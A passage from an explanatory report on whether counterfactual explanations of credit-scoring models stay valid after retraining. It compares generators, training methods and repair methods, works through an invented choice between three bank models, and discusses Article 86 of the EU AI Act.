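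| Generator | Two digits: worked originally | Two digits: cross-model validity | More digits: worked originally | More digits: cross-model validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 100% | 81% | 100% | 95% |
| CounteRGAN | 15% | 90% | 47% | 79% |
| C3LT | 65% | 99% | 100% | 100% |

REVISE produced more stable counterfactuals for the less accurate classifier, while CounteRGAN did so for the more accurate one. The two classifiers performed different tasks, so accuracy may not be the reason. Still, a study that used only one generator could have found a trend in either direction, depending on which one it used.

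When Sahatova and colleagues added slight noise to the images, REVISE always found a valid counterfactual, but its counterfactuals changed most relative to the noise. A new search can follow a different path from an almost identical starting point. CounteRGAN's counterfactuals changed less, but on the task with more digits, only 43% were valid at the lowest noise level and 36% at the highest.

### Dividing the instability between classifier and generator

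To work out how much of the instability comes from the classifier and how much from the generator, researchers have to test every classifier with every generator and measure stability each time. Artelt and colleagues did so for three classifiers and two generators. Christodoulou and Sun also report every pairing of logistic regression, the forest and the network with NICE and DiCE, for Adult Income at low and medium noise. The other experiments do not meet this requirement. Moreira and colleagues measured mostly distance; Brughmans, Melis and Martens compared only the generators; and Sahatova and colleagues used a single network design.

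Each complete grid has six medians, and a standard analysis of variance splits the variation among them into three parts: the difference between the generators' averages, the differences between the classifiers' averages, and a remainder. The remainder combines chance with changes in how the classifiers rank under different generators. Neither paper includes this calculation, but the published medians give the following shares, rounded to whole percentages.

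| Grid | Generator | Classifier | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, input sensitivity | 99% | under 1% | 1% |
| Breast cancer, input sensitivity | 65% | 31% | 5% |
| Digits, input sensitivity | 89% | 8% | 4% |
| Adult Income, drift at low noise | under 1% | 11% | 89% |
| Adult Income, drift at medium noise | 72% | 9% | 19% |

The generator has the largest share in four of the five grids, which supports the view that it matters more. The exception is Adult Income at low noise, where NICE and DiCE had almost the same average drift but the network ranked at opposite ends under the two methods. In that grid, it makes little sense to call either the classifier or the generator stable by itself.

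The same kind of reversal can occur with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that a prediction depended on but are not counterfactuals. In chest X-ray experiments published in July 2026, three networks all had AUCs above 99%, yet their stability rankings reversed when the heatmap method changed. InceptionV3 ranked first with LayerCAM, and DenseNet201 ranked first with GradCAM++.

The percentages depend heavily on what goes into the grid. Adding a generator with drift as high as the integer program's on German Credit would push the generator's share close to 100%, and comparing two versions of NICE might reduce it to almost nothing. A large share can also correspond to a small difference in stability. On breast cancer, the most and least stable combinations differ by only 11%, because most of the movement came from noise that affected all six combinations. None of the grids was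 designed to include both accurate and inaccurate classifiers, so the classifier's small shares don't show that a large difference in accuracy would have a small effect.

A bank can also choose one generator and keep it, so its applicants never see the disagreement with the other nine. If that generator is exact, like Russell's integer program, the classifier and the distance measure determine the closest counterfactual, apart from ties. Any change in the same applicant's counterfactual after retraining must then come from the classifier. The choice of generator still influences how much a change in the classifier affects the applicant. For example, data-supported advice survived a change of credit model more often than the closest advice did.

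Testing whether accuracy matters once the generator is fixed would require a larger experiment, with several generators and classifiers of clearly different accuracy trained on the same data. The training runs and searches would also need to be repeated to tell whether a reversal like the one between NICE and DiCE is a real effect of the combination of generator and classifier or an accident of one run.

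## Choosing a model when its decisions must be explained

A bank has to choose its model before anyone has run that experiment. Researchers have proposed three ways to keep a model's explanations stable: pick the most stable of several equally accurate models, train the model for more stable explanations, or keep the most accurate model and repair its counterfactuals. A fourth proposal is to choose each replacement model partly by whether it would approve applicants who follow the advice they have already received.

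### Picking among near-equals

Many models with practically the same accuracy can usually be built for a task, and Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) argue in *Model Multiplicity* that developers can therefore choose among them by other criteria. If nobody states those criteria, the choice is left to chance. The three researchers want developers to write down a "meta-rule", a list of conditions that a model must meet, with a reason for each. Their example for a lender requires accuracy above 95%, features taken only from the applicant's recent banking activity, and nearly equal true positive rates across demographic groups.

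A bank could add a minimum cross-model validity to such a list. Black, Raghavan and Barocas don't propose this, but they suggest choosing models that make it easier for refused people to get a different result, for example by relying less on features that nobody can change. This need not reduce accuracy. A bank that looks only at accuracy might choose a model like the random forest in Christodoulou and Sun's noisy credit data, which was more accurate than the network but drifted more.

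More accurate models will not necessarily remove the need to choose between models. Models close to the best possible accuracy would have to agree, but Black, Raghavan and Barocas point out that most real models are far from that limit. Developers often gain accuracy by using more flexible models, whose predictions vary more from one training run to the next. In one illustration, a straight boundary is about 75% accurate and a winding one 92%, but the winding boundary passes close to many more cases, so a small shift in it changes more decisions.

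It is hard to justify the choice of model to a particular person. A refused applicant can ask why the bank did not use an equally accurate model that would have approved her or given her easier advice. The bank cannot answer her by citing a high average validity, because some of the people whose advice fails under the chosen model would have had lasting advice under a rejected one. Black, Raghavan and Barocas accept that no choice suits everyone. They treat the bank's written reasons for its choice as the justification, and they want the bank to also record how much time and money it had to search for a model.

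Several models may still satisfy the rule. One of their suggestions is to let those models vote, because the majority decision disagrees least, on average, with a randomly drawn model. Voting makes decisions more stable, but it helps the closest counterfactuals less because they lie where the vote is nearly tied, as Forel and colleagues found with forests.

Lenders also have to weigh stability against other criteria. Black, Raghavan and Barocas argued in 2022 that, under US lending law, a lender risks liability if it passes over an equally accurate model with smaller disparities between protected groups. On this reading, a bank could not automatically choose a model with more stable explanations over an equally accurate one with smaller racial disparities.

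### Training for steadier explanations

Instead of searching among finished models, a bank can change how it trains them. Meyer, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations*, studied two ordinary training choices. One was weight decay, which penalises large weights. The other was curvature, or how sharply the network's slope changes from point to point. They lowered it by replacing the common activation function ReLU, which has a corner, with a smooth one called softplus. For a network that continues training on changed data, they prove that

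change in weights ≤ √(L d / γ) + C

where d is the distance between the old and new datasets, L limits how steeply the old model can change, γ is the strength of the weight decay and C is a small constant. Making the weight decay four times as strong therefore halves the first term. The proof assumes that training finds a unique minimum, which is doubtful for neural networks.

The experiments supported this. In one, Meyer and colleagues trained networks to predict whether a country's life expectancy was above the global median, first on data from before 2012 and then from scratch on the full dataset. The average change in the gradient, which records how strongly each feature affects the score, was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a little and 0.003 with ten times as much. At the middle setting, switching to the softplus activation function cut the change to 0.076. Explanations became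 more stable with little change in accuracy. Meyer and colleagues advise using the strongest weight decay that does not reduce accuracy, and continuing to train the old model instead of starting again.

They tested four methods that score the importance of each feature (gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and SHAP), but no counterfactuals. Part of the fall in gradient change is also automatic, because weight decay shrinks the weights and smaller weights give smaller gradients. But weight decay also made the same features more likely to stay at the top of the list with the same sign, which smaller gradients alone can't explain.

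A flatter score could make counterfactuals less stable. Suppose retraining lowers every applicant's score by 0.02. If the score rises by 0.1 for each extra $1,000 of income, the income needed for approval goes up by $200. If weight decay has flattened the score so that it rises by only 0.02 per $1,000, the income needed goes up by $1,000. But weight decay should also make the scores change less with retraining, so the net effect, which would be easy to measure, could go either way.

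Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, do train with counterfactuals. In each round, their program searches for counterfactuals for a sample of the training cases and uses them in two ways:

- It compares each finished counterfactual with a randomly chosen real case from the desired class, and adjusts the model to raise the real case's score and lower the counterfactual's. Over many rounds, this makes it harder to reach the desired class with a record that looks unlike real ones.
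- It takes a version of each counterfactual from early in the search, when the record has barely changed, and trains the model to keep giving it the original label. This makes the model less sensitive to tiny changes.

The developer can also protect features such as age. The program then ignores any difference in age between the counterfactual and the real case, so the model tends to rely more on features that people can change.

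Across nine datasets, the counterfactuals were on average 16% closer to real cases of the desired class. With age or another feature protected, the average distance to a counterfactual fell by 18%. The results varied widely, with a 66% fall on Give Me Some Credit and an 18% rise on data about credit card defaults. With no features protected, the distance on Give Me Some Credit was 22% greater than under ordinary training.

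Altmeyer and colleagues report that accuracy was largely unaffected, falling by at most about one percentage point on the synthetic data, but that it fell substantially on Give Me Some Credit. They suspect that meaningless associations had inflated the ordinary model's accuracy there, because that accuracy dropped quickly when they changed the inputs slightly. But those associations helped classify ordinary test cases, so a bank that switched would make more mistakes about applicants like the ones in that dataset.

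The search also failed more often. It found a valid counterfactual for 68% of people in the Adult Income data, compared with 99% under ordinary training, and for 72% in the credit card data, compared with 100%. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that a longer search would find more. More importantly, they never retrained a model and tested the old counterfactuals on it. Counterfactuals that resemble real cases might stay valid longer, as the data-supported ones in Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiments usually did, but nobody has shown this for Altmeyer and colleagues' method.

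### Keeping the accurate model and repairing its advice

The third approach, which RobX and ElliCE also use, keeps the classifier unchanged and sets stricter requirements for the counterfactual. CROCE, the method in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, trains 40 extra models on random resamples of the training data. It averages their scores for every training case and fits a generative model of how cases are distributed at each average score. It then looks for the nearest realistic point with an average score of at least γ, a threshold the bank sets.

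The paper describes γ as the share of models that must agree, but it is an average score. If all 40 models give a point 0.7, they all approve it. If 28 give it 1 and 12 give it 0, the average is still 0.7, but 30% of the models reject it.

In the harder of two tests, the researchers trained 30 new models on data that was not used to train the original. The table shows the share of new models that gave the counterfactuals the intended outcome, and how far the counterfactuals were from the original cases. The ordinary generator is a similar method without the consensus requirement.

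| Data and classifier | Accuracy | Ordinary generator | CROCE, γ = 0.7 | CROCE, γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC, neural network | 71.1% | 65.4%, distance 1.79 | 92.9%, distance 2.20 | 96.6%, distance 2.56 |
| HELOC, logistic regression | 68.1% | 41.7%, distance 1.80 | 99.9%, distance 3.38 | 100%, distance 4.41 |
| Diabetes, neural network | 77.9% | 74.3%, distance 0.71 | 90.2%, distance 0.63 | 96.0%, distance 0.78 |
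| Diabetes, logistic regression | 75.2% | 38.6%, distance 0.75 | 96.3%, distance 1.90 | 97.7%, distance 2.41 |

This is a strong argument for repair. On HELOC, the bank could keep its network, lose no accuracy, and raise validity from 65% to 93% by asking applicants to change 22% more. Raising validity further required much larger changes. Setting γ to 0.9 gave 97.7% validity at a distance of 3.25, which is 81% further than the ordinary advice.

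On both datasets in the table, the more accurate classifier had higher validity with the ordinary generator, at about the same distance, and it needed much smaller changes after CROCE repaired the advice. The same happened on a third, synthetic dataset, where the network was 99.7% accurate and logistic regression 85.3%. Accuracy might be the reason for the steadier explanations, but the classifiers also differ in kind. A logistic regression whose score is nearly flat around the threshold would give the same result, because a small change in its weights would move the boundary a long way. Comparing networks of different accuracy would help separate the two possible causes.

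The objection to repair is that applicants must make larger changes. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026), in *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, add that this burden is uneven. They ran three repair methods, including ElliCE, at several strengths on 36 datasets from fairness research and three more chosen or built for the purpose. Counterfactuals that survived retraining tended to lie where favourable outcomes clearly outnumber unfavourable ones. Those regions mostly reflect the behaviour of the majority, so people in smaller groups may have to change more to reach them.

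To measure this, they multiplied each group's average distance to its counterfactuals by the share of the group that the model refused, and took the largest gap between groups. On most datasets the gap grew as validity rose, partly because it is a difference and grows when all distances grow. If two groups have to move 1.0 and 1.2 on average, and a stricter method doubles both distances, the gap doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 although the second group still has to move 20% further than the first. A ratio would better show whether repair treats the groups less equally. But some methods also kept increasing the distances after validity had stopped improving, so people had to change more with no benefit.

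### Making the bank honour its advice

Ganesh and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption, made in most work on repair, that the next model is a random draw from all the acceptable ones. Under that assumption, applicants have to protect themselves against every possible model. Because the bank chooses the model, Ganesh and colleagues propose that it train k acceptable models and deploy one that accepts the counterfactuals the bank has already given out.

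If a random acceptable model would honour someone's advice with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent models does so is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each of three models independently has a 0.6 probability of accepting an applicant who follows the bank's advice, the probability that at least one accepts her is 1 − 0.4³ = 0.936. A bank that wants to keep its promise to her 93.6% of the time therefore only needs to give advice that 60% of models would accept, so she has less to change. The gain is largest for applicants with mid-range probabilities. With three models, a probability of 0.6 rises by 0.34, while 0.1 rises by 0.17 and 0.95 by only 0.05.

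The formula applies to one person, but a bank deploys one model for everyone. Suppose 100 people have followed their advice, each with p = 0.6, and each model accepts or rejects each person independently. Each of three models then accepts about 60 people, give or take 5, and the best of the three accepts about 64, far fewer than the 94 that the formula might seem to imply. With 3,000 people, the best of three would accept less than 61%. Choosing among models helps more if some accept far more of these people than others do. In the extreme case, where each model accepts either everybody or nobody, the chance that at least one of the three accepts everybody is 93.6%.

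Ganesh and colleagues acknowledged this gap and tested the realistic version. They trained 100 models on resampled new data and kept those whose loss was within 0.01 of the reference. From 10 or 100 draws, they chose the model under which the most old advice still worked. Validity rose, more with 100 draws than with 10, and mostly where it had started at a middling level. Where it started near zero, it stayed there. They show the gains only in plots, so a typical figure is hard to give. The formula also assumes that the bank samples evenly from all acceptable models, which current methods don't do.

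A more lenient model will approve more applicants who followed the old advice, so the bank should check that the model it chooses does not simply approve more people. The promise applies only at that bank, whereas advice that satisfies many models may also help with another lender.

### A worked choice between three models

The figures in this example are invented. A bank expects to make 10,000 decisions, 3,000 of them refusals, and has three candidate models. The counterfactual explanations from all three involve changes of about the same size.

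| Model | Accuracy | Errors | Cross-model validity | People whose advice survives retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 86.0% | 1,400 | 62% | 1,860 |
| B | 85.6% | 1,440 | 88% | 2,640 |
| C | 82.0% | 1,800 | 95% | 2,850 |

Choosing B over A means 40 more errors, but 780 more people get lasting advice, or almost 20 for each extra error. Choosing C over B means 360 more errors, and 210 more people get lasting advice, or about 0.6 for each extra error. B looks like a good choice, but C is a poor one unless lasting advice is worth more than a correct decision.

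These totals count everyone who receives advice, but only applicants who follow it can be let down by it. If one refused applicant in ten follows the advice, B helps 78 more people than A but still makes 40 more errors, and C helps 21 more than B but makes 360 more errors. The choice between A and B is then closer, and the bank would want to know what kind of errors the 40 are. Approving someone who defaults costs the bank money and may leave the borrower in debt, while wrongly refusing someone deprives them of a loan they would have repaid.

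The bank should also ask whether A is really more accurate. With 2,000 test cases, the standard error of an accuracy of 86% is

√(0.86 × 0.14 / 2,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

which is twice the difference between A and B. Comparing the models on the same cases gives a sharper answer, because the cases that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. A is right about 1,720 of the 2,000 and B about 1,712. Suppose A alone is right about 44 cases and B alone about 36. The difference of 8 cases has a standard error of about √80, or 9 cases, so the gap in accuracy is 0.4 points with a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 1.3.

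The test shows no clear difference between A and B, but that does not prove they are equal. If the bank had decided in advance to accept a loss of at most one point, B would not yet qualify, because the interval reaches 1.3. With 8,000 test cases and the same pattern of disagreement, the interval would run from about 0 to 0.8, and B would qualify. C would likely fail any such test because it is four points behind A.

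### Measuring validity before choosing

The validity figures need as much care as the accuracy figures. A bank could measure both as follows:

1. Before seeing any results, fix the generator, the distance measure, the features that applicants can change and the largest acceptable loss of accuracy. Set some data aside for a final check.
2. Train each candidate at least five times with different seeds.
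3. Compare the candidates' accuracy on the same test cases, separately for people who repaid and people who defaulted. Drop any candidate that loses too much.
4. Take the people whom all the remaining models refuse, and generate a counterfactual for each person under each model. Record the distances and how often the generator fails.
5. Retrain every model 20 times in the way the bank really updates its models, for example on a later year's data with a new seed.
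6. For each retrained model, take the people it would still refuse if they changed nothing, and calculate the share whose old counterfactuals it accepts. Average these shares for each original model, and use the variation between the averages to judge the differences between candidates.
7. Choose a model and measure it again on the data set aside. The winner of a comparison has often been lucky, so its second result will tend to be lower.

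Three candidates require 300 retrainings, fewer than Miller and Blume ran in their simulation. Using the same generator throughout matters because switching can reverse the ranking, as switching between NICE and DiCE did on Adult Income. Step 6 leaves out people whom the new model would have approved anyway, since their success doesn't show whether the advice worked.

A candidate model can still score well because its counterfactuals go further past the decision boundary. To correct for this, the bank can use a repair method to bring every candidate to the same validity, say 90%, and then compare how much applicants would have to change. This means judging each model together with its repaired counterfactuals. A slightly less accurate model would be worth choosing only if it gave equally reliable advice that required smaller changes from applicants.

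### Is a steady explanation of a worse model worth having?

A stable explanation of a wrong decision is of little use to the person who receives it. An applicant whom the bank wrongly refuses needs the loan more than she needs advice that will still work in two years. A model's explanations can also be stable only because the model never changes. If a bank refuses everyone with less than $6,000 in savings and never updates that rule, its explanations have a cross-model validity of 100%, however badly the rule predicts who repays.

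This objection succeeds against Model C, which makes hundreds of extra mistakes without any benefit to the people affected. It is much weaker against Model B, because the bank has little evidence that B is worse. If B does make 40 more errors in 10,000 decisions, those errors do harm, but so does telling 780 more people to change their finances in ways that the next model will not accept. Accuracy does not measure this second harm, because it reflects only whether each decision was correct when the model made it.

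Whether a counterfactual explanation stays valid after retraining matters mainly to people who want a different result later. For someone who only wants to know whether the bank used the wrong income figure, a more stable but less accurate model offers no advantage.

It also matters whether the advice makes people better borrowers. A bank that honours its advice gains good customers if following it, for example by paying off debts, lowers the risk of default, but it makes bad loans if the advice only changes how an application looks. Ganesh and colleagues warn that lending to people who are very unlikely to repay can be predatory. A bank would therefore do best to decide beforehand how much accuracy it will give up, and to compare how long the advice lasts only among models that are already good enough.

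### What Article 86 of the EU AI Act requires

European law now gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions made with AI. The European Commission's AI Act Service Desk publishes the text, *Article 86*, as amended in July 2026. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III of the Act, except the critical infrastructure systems in point 2. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

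Such a person can ask the organisation that used the system, which the Act calls the deployer, for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision. Union or national law can make exceptions, and the article applies only where Union law does not already provide the same right. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that Annex III includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. A refused loan applicant could therefore rely on the article.

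On a plain reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although amendments to the Act make the date less clear. *EU AI Act: Article 113* reproduces the original timetable, under which the Act applied in general from that date, and Article 86 was not among the exceptions. The amendments postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. They took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, whereas Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

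A lender might dispute that by arguing that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, because the amendments postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk. An applicant could reply that Article 86 identifies the systems by their listing in Annex III, which already exists. The wording of Article 86 does not settle which reading is correct.

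Article 86 concerns the decision the organisation has taken, not the next one. It does not mention stability or require counterfactuals or any particular level of accuracy. A bank could tell the applicant how Model A contributed to her refusal and which elements mattered most, then replace Model A with Model C a month later. The article would not oblige the bank to accept her when she comes back with an income of $45,000.
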